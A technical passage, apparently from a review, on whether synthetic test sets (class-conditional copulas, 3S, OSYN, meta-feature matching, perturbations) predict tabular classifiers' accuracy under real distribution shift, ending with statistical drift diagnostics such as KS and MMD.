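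Class-conditional generation avoids the problem by giving each row the label of the class that it came from. But it usually changes P(Y|X), which is concept shift. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic data, real errors*, note that generators of this kind model the features given the class, and that Bayes' rule then determines the class given the features. If Q is the synthetic distribution and the class proportions stay the same, the odds of the positive class are

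Q(Y=1|x) / Q(Y=0|x) = [Q(x|Y=1) / Q(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)].

P(Y|X) stays the same only if the generator keeps the first ratio on the right at its real value for every x. Suppose the classes are equally common and one combination of features is four times as common among real positives as among real negatives. A real row with that combination is positive 80% of the time. If the generator produces the combination half as often as it should among positives and twice as often among negatives, the ratio falls from 4 to 1, and a synthetic row with the same features is positive only half the time. The classifier was right to predict "positive" for that combination, but its accuracy on those rows falls from 80% on real data to 50% on synthetic data because the labels changed.

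A tester could also ask another model to label the rows, but the score then measures agreement with that model. With two classes, if the tested classifier is wrong on a share a of the rows, the labelling model on a share b, and both on a share c, they agree on a share

1 − a − b + 2c.

If a classifier and the model that labelled the test set are each wrong on 10% of the rows, the classifier's measured accuracy is 100% when they make the same mistakes and 80% when they are never wrong on the same row. A perfect score for shared mistakes is a serious problem in a robustness test, because two models trained on the same data may well fail on the same unfamiliar rows.

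### A perfect classifier that scores 50%

The earlier example of three signs shows how misleading the labels can be. In a version with continuous features, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and let a case be positive when x₁x₂x₃ > 0. A classifier that has learned this rule scores 100% on real data.

As before, no single feature or pair of features distinguishes the classes. The positive cases divide evenly among the four corners (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +) of the cube. Across these corners, any two features take each combination of signs exactly once. The same is true of the negative cases in the other four corners.

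A Gaussian copula fitted to either class therefore spreads its samples evenly over the whole cube. Half of the synthetic "positives" fall in corners where the true label is negative. The perfect classifier scores 50%, and no other classifier can do better on average.

The synthetic features have the same distribution as the real ones, since both fill the cube evenly. If the tester replaces the generated labels with labels from the true rule, the perfect classifier scores 100% again, so the generated labels caused the whole 50-point drop.

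The drop shows that the classifier uses a three-way interaction. This is a weakness if the interaction won't hold in use, but the test doesn't measure whether it will. A classifier that labels every case positive scores 50% on both the real and the synthetic data, so ranking classifiers by their drop would put this useless classifier first.

### The synthetic ceiling

One control for this loss of information is the synthetic ceiling, the accuracy that a model trained on synthetic data reaches on fresh data from the same generator. It estimates how predictable the synthetic labels are. In the three-feature example the ceiling is 50%, so no model could do better on the synthetic data than the perfect classifier does.

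Suppose the ceiling is 90% for the classifier that fell from 95% to 72%. The drop then splits into two parts:

95 − 72 = (95 − 90) + (90 − 72) = 5 + 18.

About 5 points of the drop reflect information that the generator lost. The other 18 are points that another model could have scored on the synthetic data but this classifier did not.

Some or all of the 18-point drop could occur even if the classifier had learned the best rule for the training distribution, because that rule may not be the best one for the synthetic distribution. The most accurate prediction at each input is the more common class there. If the generator reverses which class is more common at some inputs, a classifier that predicts the class that used to be more common will usually be wrong there, and a model trained on the synthetic data will learn the reversed rule.

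A generator that preserves rank correlations can do this. In an invented example, a file has equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine insurance claims, and two features whose marginal distributions are the same in both classes. Among fraudulent claims, the features have a rank correlation of 0.1, but 3% of the claims are in the top 5% on both features. Among genuine claims, the correlation is 0.5, but 0.1% are in the top 5% on both. About 97% of the claims in the file that are in the top 5% on both features are therefore fraudulent.

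A Gaussian copula fitted to each class keeps the two correlations, which determine how often both features are extreme together in the synthetic data. About 0.4% of the synthetic fraudulent claims are in the top 5% on both features, compared with 1.3% of the synthetic legitimate claims. Only about 23% of the synthetic claims that are extreme on both features are therefore fraudulent, so the classifier that learned the correct rule misclassifies most of them.

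Reversals like this could account for all 18 points. Suppose that at every input in the synthetic data the more common class makes up 90% of the rows, which gives a ceiling of 90%. Suppose also that the generator has reversed the majority for 22.5% of the rows. The best possible classifier for the real data then scores

0.775 × 90% + 0.225 × 10% = 72%.

A remainder of 18 points is a reason to look at the misclassified rows, preferably with someone who can judge the correct labels. Testing a second classifier with similar accuracy on real data also helps. If it scores 85% on the same synthetic rows, the lost information cannot explain the 13-point difference, because both classifiers were scored against the same labels. The second classifier relies less on whatever the generator changed, but this is an advantage only if the same change occurs in actual use.

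The ceiling also depends on which model is used to measure it. Van Breugel and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on synthetic cancer records from CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables, and tested each on synthetic and real records. XGBoost had the highest average AUC on synthetic records (0.885) but came fourth on real ones (0.838). Logistic regression rose from fourth to first, with 0.869 on real records. Their explanation is that complex models can copy the generator's errors, which also appear in the synthetic test set.

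This copying is a serious flaw for someone who wants to predict real performance. For a fixed type of network on five datasets, the average score was 0.841 on synthetic data and 0.738 on real data. The copying is less of a problem for a ceiling, because the aim is to find out how well any model can predict the synthetic labels, errors included. A ceiling measured with logistic regression could be too low, which would hide part of the remainder. Training several kinds of model and using the highest score is safer, with the model chosen on one synthetic sample and scored on another.

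### Shuffling each column within each class

The ceiling does not show which kind of dependence the classifier relied on, so a second control permutes every column independently within each class. Within a class, this keeps each feature's distribution but removes all dependence between features, including the correlations that a rank-preserving test set keeps.

*Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) used this shuffle to test whether a classifier exploits dependence between features. *A peek into the black box* (Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to find which groups of features a classifier uses together.

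In a parity task with two features, a case is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The rank correlation between them is then 0.75 among positives and −0.75 among negatives, so a Gaussian copula fitted separately to each class keeps part of the pattern. About 78% of synthetic positives have matching signs, and about 78% of synthetic negatives have opposite signs.

| Label depends on | Real data | Rank-preserving | Shuffled within class | Synthetic ceiling |
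|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of two features | 100% | 78% | 50% | 78% |
| Signs of three features | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first four columns of results show the perfect classifier's scores. The last column shows the best score any model could reach on the rank-preserving set. With two features, keeping the correlations raises accuracy by 28 points. With three, it makes no difference, because the label depends on structure that pairwise correlations don't capture.

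In the running example, the classifier scores 72% on the rank-preserving set. If it scored 70% on the shuffled data, the correlations would contribute only 2 points, so the classifier would depend mainly on more complex structure. If it scored 50%, they would contribute 22 points. If it scored 85%, the dependence that the copula added would be hurting accuracy more than having no dependence at all.

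Shuffling can also make a task easier. Imagine three tests that always give the same result and are right 80% of the time. A majority vote among them is right 80% of the time. After shuffling within each class, each test is still right 80% of the time but their errors are independent, so the majority is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time. The shuffled data therefore need their own ceiling, and a classifier that scores well on them may simply be benefiting from evidence that has become less redundant.

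Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017), in *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, shuffled features in groups, moving the features in each group together to preserve their relationship. They trained one classifier on the original data and 250 more on shuffled versions, then tested them all on the same unshuffled rows. If the first classifier's accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the other 250 accuracies, the shuffle had broken a relationship that the classifier needed.

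They checked the method on 1,000 artificial rows in which two features predicted the class only when taken together. A random forest and a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes) relied on the pair staying together to predict accurately, but naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, did not. *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (2016), a longer account of the method, reports the same difference.

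On real data, the classifiers often used few interactions between features. A random forest trained on the diabetes dataset was 70.3% accurate. When all eight features were shuffled separately, the middle 90% of its accuracies ranged from 69.8% to 74.0%. At the other extreme, the support vector machine for classifying vehicles needed 15 of its 18 features to stay in one group.

These experiments retrain the classifier, so they measure how useful the dependence is to a learning method. The control described here shuffles the test rows and leaves the classifier unchanged, so it measures how much a trained classifier relies on the dependence. A classifier may rely on a dependence that retraining would show to be unnecessary.

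### Repeated draws

All these scores vary with the synthetic sample. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is 1.4 points for an accuracy of 72% and 0.9 points for a ceiling of 90%. If the two come from separate samples, the standard error of the 18-point gap between them is about 1.7 points. Generating more rows is an easy way to reduce this error.

Generating more synthetic rows does not reduce the error in the generator, which comes from the limited real data it was fitted to. If the generator estimates the correlations of a small class badly, every synthetic sample from that fit will contain the same mistake. To account for this uncertainty, a tester can resample the real rows with replacement, refit the generator, draw a new test set and repeat these steps perhaps 20 times. Each repetition should also recalculate the ceiling and the shuffled score.

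The variation between fits can be large. In the cancer records experiment by van Breugel and colleagues, the synthetic AUC for XGBoost had a standard deviation of 0.085 across 20 runs, nearly twice the 0.047 gap between its average synthetic and real scores. A Gaussian copula has fewer parameters than CTGAN and may vary less, but a single draw isn't enough to tell. Van Breugel and colleagues recommend using several synthetic datasets from separately trained generators, and found that even five improved the models they trained on synthetic data. They also warn that all the datasets come from the same real rows, so repetition cannot correct a bias that every fit shares.

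A second real test sample is a useful baseline. If accuracy differs by 3 points between two random halves of the real test data, a 3-point drop on synthetic data is weak evidence that the shift reduces accuracy.

### Impossible rows

Critics of permutation importance, a related method, would object to the test rows. Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's column and recording the loss of accuracy. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this is misleading when features depend on each other, because it forces the model to extrapolate into regions with little or no data. For example, if a model includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates rows that describe pregnant men.

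In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 rows in which the outcome was x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ was irrelevant. The two features came from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9, so almost no rows had one feature high and the other low. Near the data, the predictions depended almost entirely on x₁. In the corners with almost no data, they depended on x₂ as well. A leaf that covers a point with high x₁ and low x₂ may contain training rows where both are high, which lead to the right prediction, or rows where both are low, which lead to a wrong one. Shuffling x₂ put many rows in these corners, so x₂ seemed important.

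Neural networks had a different problem in the empty corners, where their predictions varied much more from one trained network to the next than they did near the data.

A larger simulation had ten features and a linear outcome. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, ranking features by shuffling them in forests and networks placed both above three others with exactly the same effect on the outcome, and often above one with a larger effect. Linear regression kept the correct order, because a linear model that is accurate near the data is also accurate at the points far from the data that shuffling creates.

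A drop in accuracy on a synthetic shifted test set may reflect predictions on rows that describe impossible cases. Such rows have no correct label, so an "error" on them has no clear meaning.

Preserving rank correlations reduces the problem. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 under a Gaussian copula, 14% of rows have one feature above its median and the other below. Shuffling the features independently raises that share to 50%, while a test set that preserves rank correlations keeps it near 14%.

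Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use the same idea to fix permutation importance. They object that permutation can create impossible rows, such as retired children or people who left school before they were born. One of their remedies converts each column to normal scores and predicts one feature's scores from the others. It then shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the results to the original scale. The new values stay within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula.

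That guarantee has a drawback for a robustness test. If the features in each class follow a Gaussian copula, a class-conditional test set from the same kind of copula contains no impossible rows, but it also contains no shift, apart from sampling error. The test changes the data only where the real dependence has some other form, and there it can produce impossible rows, like the earlier example of hospital patients who left before they arrived.

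There is a good reply to the objection in some cases. Permutation importance is meant to describe a model on its training distribution, so extrapolation is a source of error, but a robustness test is for measuring performance on other distributions, and some deployments do produce new combinations of familiar values. In the earlier loan example, no long-standing customer had a large loan. If the lender starts offering large loans to these customers, the empty cell will fill, and a tree's arbitrary prediction for that cell will matter. The forest in the simulation above would also make real errors if a later population contained rows with high x₁ and low x₂, since the correct answer there is still x₁.

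The training data can't separate the two kinds of row. A pregnant man and a long-standing customer with a large loan are equally absent from the table, and only knowledge of the subject shows that one is impossible and the other merely new. A tester should therefore write down the rules that every real row must obey and report the score separately for synthetic rows that break them. If the 23-point drop falls to 4 points on the rows that obey the rules, most of it was about cases that the classifier will never meet. (A data-entry error could still produce an impossible row, but the right response to that is to reject the row instead of classifying it.)

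### Why a small drop is weak reassurance

A classifier can also pass the test for reasons unrelated to robustness. The test set may hardly differ from the real data, or the classifier may use few interactions, as the random forest for diabetes does. A classifier that uses few interactions would lose little accuracy when they change, but it could still be fragile in other ways.

For instance, the shortcut feature in the earlier two-feature example agreed with the label 95% of the time in training but only 20% in use. Class-conditional generation preserves the 95% agreement, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut passes the test. The same applies to any classifier that relies on a single feature, including one that detects disease from a patient's age.

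Average accuracy can also hide losses on some rows when gains on others offset them. A generator that weakens the correlation between redundant yes-or-no features, as random tie-breaking does, can make some rows easier to classify, as in the example of the three tests. Scores for each class and for important groups would reveal some of these losses.

The test also cannot detect failures outside the training range, because every feature stays within its observed range. The earlier tree that compared x₂ with x₁ could be right only half the time when both features exceeded 10, but a rank-preserving test set built from its training data would contain no such rows, regardless of its size or the copula used.

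## Do synthetic shifts predict failures on real shifted data?

Before using a classifier on new patients, a hospital wants to know how much accuracy the classifier will lose, or at least which of several classifiers will do best. Researchers have compared predictions from synthetic tests with real results for images and a few tabular datasets. The predictions were fairly close when the tester knew something about the new population, but general-purpose image corruptions predicted little.

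### Predicting the loss and predicting the ranking

Suppose three classifiers score 80%, 75% and 70% on real shifted data. One synthetic test gives them 65%, 60% and 55%, which ranks them correctly but underestimates each one's accuracy by 15 points. A second test gives them 76%, 77% and 72%, which is off by at most 4 points but ranks the second classifier first. The first test is better for choosing among the three, but a hospital that needs at least 75% accuracy would do better with the second, because the first would lead it to reject the two classifiers that meet that requirement.

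A synthetic test should also predict how models rank on real shifts better than ID accuracy does, since ID accuracy already ranks them well on many of these shifts.

### Image corruptions and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues allowed for this by using effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. They measured it for their ImageNet models on synthetic and natural shifts. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression. They also included adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that make a model misclassify an image.

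Among models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the re-collected ImageNet test set, accounting for about 6% of the variance. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

A strong correlation is hard to find on the re-collected test set because models differ little in effective robustness there, and sampling error obscures many of the differences. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts. No single corruption consistently predicted robustness to all of them. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but training on either one did not make models substantially more robust to the natural shifts between datasets.

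Synthetic tests were more predictive when the real change resembled the synthetic one. Two of the natural test sets measure whether a model stays correct across neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to a person. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks beat their predicted accuracy on these sets by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points. However, the ResNet-50 models trained this way were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the two sets than ordinary ResNet-50 models, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy.

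Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, cite earlier evidence that robustness to synthetic blur is highly predictive of robustness to real blur. They asked whether a better choice of corruptions could also predict robustness to broader natural shifts. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one helped a network with another. They then sorted corruptions with similar patterns of transfer into six groups, including blurs, spatial changes and colour distortions.

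They then tested 21 models on thousands of random selections of corruptions. For each selection, they calculated the correlation between the models' shift gaps on the corrupted images and on each of five natural test sets. Selections balanced across the six groups of corruptions averaged higher correlations than unbalanced ones. The average was 0.716 with one corruption from each group and 0.748 with three from each, compared with 0.668 with six corruptions from only two groups. Two existing corruption benchmarks averaged 0.702 and 0.650.

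These correlations look much stronger than 0.24, but they are between shift gaps, not measures of effective robustness. Two sets of gaps can be closely related even if no model has any effective robustness. Suppose three hypothetical models follow the earlier probit line exactly, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4 for a natural shift and −0.8 for a synthetic one.

| ID accuracy | Gap on the natural shift (points) | Gap on the synthetic shift (points) |
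|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.9 | 28.3 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 21.5 |
| 95% | 5.7 | 14.9 |

The correlation between the two gaps is above 0.99, but effective robustness is zero for every model on both shifts, so ID accuracy alone would have predicted the ranking. Laugros and colleagues report checking that the models had comparable ID accuracy, but their models range from ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101, whose ImageNet accuracies usually differ by several points. ID accuracy may therefore explain part of the correlation.

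Their selections also did worse on the re-collected ImageNet test set, with a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.857 and 0.920 for the existing benchmarks. A broad mix of corruptions is therefore reasonable when the future shift is unknown, but it is not the best choice for every shift.

Later work uses generated images instead of fixed corruptions. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes a collection of models, shifted datasets and true accuracies for training an evaluator that estimates accuracy without labels. Diffusion models generate the shifted images, and a second model removes those that no longer match their class. An evaluator trained this way can be accurate on natural shifts only if those shifts cause errors similar to the ones that the generated images cause.

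Tables are harder to alter than photographs because changing a feature may change the correct label. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives this possible label change as the main difficulty with perturbing tabular features. It also reports that concept shift is common in tabular data, perhaps because tables often lack important variables.

### Moving a marginal with 3S

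The most detailed tabular evidence concerns 3S, short for "Synthetic data for Subgroup and Shift Testing", which van Breugel and colleagues introduced in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* It uses CTGAN, which trains a generator of rows against a second network that tries to tell generated rows from real ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train CTGAN on the classifier's real test set with various settings, and keep the version whose rows are closest to some held-out real rows.
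2. Choose a new marginal distribution for one or more columns.
3. Draw values from that distribution, and have the generator fill in the other columns, including the label, to match them.
4. Score the classifier on the new rows, and repeat for other shifts.

If c is the set of shifted columns, the new joint distribution is

P(other columns | c) × P_new(c).

For a continuous feature, the simplest shift moves the marginal distribution by a constant s, so that P_new(x) = P(x − s). For a binary feature, 3S changes the log odds by a constant. If the generator is accurate, shifting a feature gives covariate shift and shifting the label column gives label shift. Van Breugel and colleagues exclude concept shift.

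The generator is trained only on the real test set, so it adds no new information about the population. It can still reduce noise by applying relationships learned from the whole table where rows are scarce. Suppose a test set of 2,000 people includes 20 over the age of 80, and the tester wants to estimate a classifier's accuracy if 30% of people were over 80. Reweighting the real rows would make 30% of the score depend on those 20 people. If the classifier is right on 80% of that group, sampling error in the group alone gives the overall score a standard error of 2.7 points. A generator can create more people over 80 based on patterns it learned at ages 70 and 75, which helps if those patterns continue past 80.

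Van Breugel and colleagues compared 3S with two ways of shifting real data. The mean-shift method changes only the chosen feature, for example by making everyone ten years older while leaving their other features and labels the same, which may produce unrealistic people. Rejection sampling keeps a real row with a probability that depends on how much more common its feature value is in the shifted distribution than in the original. It doesn't alter the rows it keeps, but it may repeat a few rare ones many times.

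On five datasets, the average error in estimated accuracy ranged from 2.0 to 5.6 points for 3S, 3.3 to 19.3 for the mean-shift method, and 15.9 to 25.1 for rejection sampling. The mean-shift method did better than 3S for large downward shifts in US prostate cancer records, with an error of 2.6 points compared with 5.5.

Van Breugel and colleagues measured the true accuracies in this comparison on shifted data that they created by rejection sampling from a much larger set of real rows, not on data from a naturally shifted population. This sampling does not change the distribution of the other columns given the shifted feature, as 3S assumes. The results therefore show how well the generator worked, but not whether natural shifts satisfy that assumption.

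Two further experiments used natural shifts. In one, classifiers trained on US prostate cancer records predicted death in UK patients. In the other, classifiers trained on Covid-19 patients in southern Brazil classified patients in the north. 3S received the marginal distributions of some features in the new population, but no complete rows and no labels. The table shows the average error in the estimated performance.

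| Basis of the estimate | US to UK (points) | South to north Brazil (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3S | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary test set from the training population | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Rejection sampling of that test set | 15.9 | 14.2 |
| Confidence above a threshold (ATC) | 22.7 | 19.0 |
| Difference in average confidence (DOC) | 17.5 | 16.3 |
| Importance reweighting (IM) | 19.0 | 17.8 |

(The US-to-UK averages are over the seven models with published errors and differ slightly from the published averages.) The last three methods did poorly even though they had the advantage of using all the unlabelled rows from the new population. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest this is because the methods rely on predicted probabilities, which are less suitable in models other than neural networks.

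This is the strongest evidence that a synthetic tabular test can predict the size of a real loss. 3S also ranked the models in the same order as the UK data did. But both cancer datasets were balanced to contain equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, although 94% of the original US patients survived. Balancing removed any difference in death rates between the countries, a shift that a real deployment would face.

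The accuracy of 3S also depended on which features the tester knew about. When the tester knew only the age distribution of UK patients, the estimate was noticeably off. It improved as the team added a marker of disease severity, then treatment and cancer stage. Van Breugel and colleagues explain that patients of the same age differ between the two countries, so changing only the age distribution of the US data does not make it match the UK data.

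A low average error can hide a large error for one model. In the Brazilian experiment, 3S's estimate was off by 2.8 points for the random forest but by 17.8 for the neural network. With these errors, if the two models had been equally accurate on northern patients, their estimates would have differed by at least 15 points. The confidence-threshold method, which was much worse on average, was off by only 3.3 points for the neural network.

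Small flaws in a generator can also cause large errors in estimated accuracy. Van Breugel and colleagues replaced CTGAN with a normalising flow as the generator for US census data. A common measure of distance between real and generated data rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and the error in estimated accuracy for the largest racial group rose from 0.3 to 16.3 points.

### Estimating error without a shift

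A synthetic test can also misjudge a classifier when there is no shift. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to estimate a trained model's error on its own population from a small labelled sample and a generator.

They divide the data space into regions, one around each labelled real row, and prove a lower bound on the true error. With a large number of synthetic rows it is approximately

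true error ≥ synthetic error − ε − B.

Here ε is the average difference in loss between the synthetic rows and the real row in the same region. If the loss is never more than 1,

B = √(½ · ln(1/δ) · Σsᵢ²),

where sᵢ is the share of synthetic rows in region i and δ is an accepted probability that the bound fails. With 500 equally filled regions and a δ of 5%, B is 5.5 percentage points. The proof assumes that the labelled rows are a random sample of the population, and that the numbers of synthetic rows in the regions follow the population's true proportions.

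Their method, OSYN, generates many rows and selects those that make the bound as high as possible. Count a wrong prediction as a loss of 1 and a correct one as 0. A synthetic row u in the region of a real row s then contributes

loss(u) − |loss(u) − loss(s)|.

If the classifier is right on s, this quantity is zero for every u. If it is wrong on s, the quantity is 1 when the classifier is also wrong on u and −1 when it is right on u. OSYN therefore searches for synthetic errors close to real errors. Once it has found enough, the bound is the error rate on the real labelled rows, weighted by the share of synthetic rows in each region, minus B. The generator supplies only the weights, and the errors are measured using real labels.

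Hoang Thanh and colleagues tested eight models on each of three financial and census datasets. OSYN's estimates were always below the true error, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. But the 500 labelled rows were not a random sample, because the team fixed the class ratio at three to two. This breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, although it also shows that reweighting can correct a biased sample. More seriously, the team trained CTGAN on the same large dataset they used to measure the true error, and in practice someone who needed an estimate would not have that dataset.

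They also scored models on ordinary synthetic rows, without OSYN's selection. For a bank marketing dataset, they used four generators, including a Gaussian copula and two neural generators, TVAE (which learns to compress and reconstruct rows) and Copula GAN.

| Basis of the error rate | Neural network | Gradient boosting | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 10.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
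| Gaussian copula | 14.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| CTGAN | 14.1% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| TVAE | 12.3% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Copula GAN | 19.2% | 19.5% | 20.0% |

Gradient boosting was the most accurate model on real data, but the neural network beat it on the rows from each of the four generators. Boosting led the network by only 0.8 points on real data, so a small error in a generator could reverse their order. On the Gaussian copula's rows, however, boosting was 3.6 points worse than the network. A tester who took these scores as a measure of robustness to a shift would conclude that boosted trees are more fragile, although there was no shift and the trees were slightly more accurate on real data. With OSYN's selection, gradient boosting came first with all four generators, as expected from an estimate that uses real labels.

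Hoang Thanh and colleagues simulated a generator drifting from the real distribution by gradually moving the class means in artificial data. The gap between OSYN's bound and a decision tree's true error grew from 1.5 to 3.7 points, almost in proportion to the divergence between the two distributions. A similar divergence would arise if a tester making a prediction about a new population guessed the shift wrongly.

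### Matching summary statistics of the target

Another approach is to match summary statistics of a whole dataset, known as meta-features, such as the spread of the features and the mutual information between features and label, which measures how much the features reveal about the label. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*, a 2025 workshop study by Deeva, Amerkhanova and Kropacheva, uses meta-features in two ways.

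In the first, an evolutionary algorithm splits a real dataset into training and test parts. It repeatedly alters the splits and keeps those whose two parts differ most in chosen meta-features, while preserving the class balance. In the second, a similar algorithm generates a synthetic dataset and adjusts it until its meta-features are close to those of a target population.

Deeva and colleagues compared logistic regression, XGBoost and two robust training methods on five pairs of source and target datasets. Splits based on mutual information and two other measures of the link between features and label lowered every model's performance. Splits based on the spread or entropy of the features had little effect. The team interprets this as a difference between concept shift and covariate shift. But labels are harder for any model to predict in a test set chosen for low mutual information, so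 part of the drop comes from how the test set was chosen.

They tried synthetic data on the two datasets where splits matched the target poorly. The synthetic data matched three of the target's meta-features. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the precision of positive predictions with the share of positive cases found.

| Dataset and model | Random split | Meta-feature split | Synthetic data | Real target |
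|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, logistic regression | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.613 | 0.596 |
| Electricity, XGBoost | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.641 | 0.633 |
| California, logistic regression | 0.823 | 0.776 | 0.636 | 0.742 |
| California, XGBoost | 0.869 | 0.831 | 0.692 | 0.738 |

On the electricity data, the synthetic test predicted both scores to within 0.02, while a random split overestimated them by about 0.20. On the California data, the synthetic test underestimated the scores. Its error for logistic regression was 0.106, larger than the random split's 0.081. Matching only two meta-features reduced the synthetic test's error to 0.063.

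Deeva and colleagues say the synthetic scores correlate strongly with real OOD performance, but their poster gives no coefficient. The published scores do not support this claim for rankings within a dataset. Across the four learners, the correlation between synthetic and target scores is −0.20 and 0.12 for the two electricity tests, and −0.82 and 0.50 for the two California tests. The two published tables list the two robust methods in different orders, which may be a mistake, but swapping the columns gives no correlation above 0.62. With only four learners, these coefficients are very uncertain, so the study provides almost no evidence about rankings, though it provides some about the size of a loss.

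The larger difficulty is that the tester must know the target's meta-features. Deeva and colleagues write that the target may be "possibly unavailable", but the algorithm still needs meta-feature values to match. The three measures that affected performance depend on the relationship between features and labels, so calculating them requires labelled target data. Anyone who has enough of that data can score the classifier on it directly. The spread and entropy of the features can be calculated from unlabelled data, but those measures had little effect on performance.

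The method could still help if a hospital would publish summary statistics but not patient records. A tester could also use typical changes in meta-features from earlier shifts as scenarios, but the result would then depend on whether the next shift resembled the earlier ones. 3S needs less information because it uses only feature marginals, which do not require labels, but it assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same.

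Matching datasets on meta-features (summary statistics) also may not preserve the ranking of trees and networks. *Revisiting Metafeatures to Explain Model Differences on Tabular Data* used results from a large tabular benchmark to look for dataset properties that explain the performance gap between the two. None was reliably associated with the gap after correction for the number of properties tested.

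### Choosing a perturbation

A tester who knows nothing about the target distribution can add random noise to the features and measure how quickly a model's performance drops. The result depends on how the tester applies the noise. Raw perturbation adds it directly to a feature's values, while quantile perturbation uses it to change a value's rank within its column, then converts the new rank back to a value.

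An invented example shows that this choice can reverse a ranking. Model A changes its prediction at one income threshold near 20,000, where each 1,000-wide income interval contains 3% of customers. Model B changes its prediction at two thresholds among high earners, where each such interval contains 0.2%. For small changes, the share of customers who cross a threshold is the density of customers there times the average size of the change.

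| Average change | Predictions that change, model A | Predictions that change, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in income | 3% | 0.4% |
| 1 percentile in position | 1% | 2% |

Raw noise makes model A look less stable, and quantile noise makes model B look less stable. Neither result is wrong, because the two kinds of noise imitate different shifts. Raw noise better imitates a data-entry system that rounds incomes badly, while quantile noise better imitates customers changing places in the income distribution.

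Shen, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation*, propose an alternative that changes related features together. They compress the table into a few components, each a weighted sum of some of the columns, and train XGBoost models to reconstruct every column from those components. They then add noise to the components and reconstruct the rows. Finally, they add back the part of each original row that the reconstruction had missed:

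new row = original row + reconstruction with noise − reconstruction without noise.

Rows change only when noise is added. Features that share a component then move together, so a customer's income and credit limit might both rise. The noise cannot move a row in a direction that the components leave out. Shen and colleagues illustrate this loss with points on a circle, where keeping only the horizontal position makes the upper and lower halves indistinguishable.

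They applied the method to simulated credit-scoring data and presented it as an alternative to raw and quantile perturbation. Simulated data cannot show which kind of noise best predicts a real lender's losses. Testing this would require a classifier's results on a later or different group of real customers.

### No direct trial of rank-preserving test sets

None of these studies built a rank-preserving test set from one population, scored both tree ensembles and neural networks on it, and compared the results with the models' accuracy in a real shifted population. The Gaussian copula in the bank marketing experiment comes closest, but it was meant to imitate the original population.

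The TableShift benchmark would make such a trial possible because it has labelled data from both populations. For each task, a researcher could build rank-preserving test sets from the ID rows alone and use them to predict the OOD accuracy of many trees and networks. The researcher should compare models within each task and measure whether adding the synthetic score to ID accuracy improves the prediction.

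Synthetic shifts may predict the size of the loss poorly, because the largest losses in TableShift came with large changes in class balance, and a class-conditional test set with the original class proportions doesn't include such changes. They might predict rankings better if the models that depend on fragile interactions in the synthetic data also depend on them in the new population. This needs to be tested, since the ranking reversed on the bank data.

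## Which shifts can statistical diagnostics detect?

Statistical diagnostics compare two samples of data directly. A tester can use them to check whether live inputs still resemble the training data, or how far a synthetic test set departs from the real table it is based on. Each diagnostic detects some kinds of change and misses others, and several detect no change in a rank-preserving test set.

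### Four ways to compare two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. Let F(x) be the share of the first sample at or below x, and G(x) the same share in the second sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

With 1,000 rows in each sample, a D above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. If a normally distributed feature moves by half a standard deviation, D is about 0.20, so the test easily detects the change. A table with 30 features needs 30 tests. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% unless the tester uses a stricter threshold.

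Comparing correlation matrices covers pairs of features. For a pair with correlation r₁ in n₁ rows and r₂ in n₂ rows, the usual statistic for normally distributed data is

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)),

which is approximately standard normal if the true correlations are equal.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It needs a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two rows are. If x and x′ are independent rows from the first distribution, and y and y′ are independent rows from the second, then

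MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

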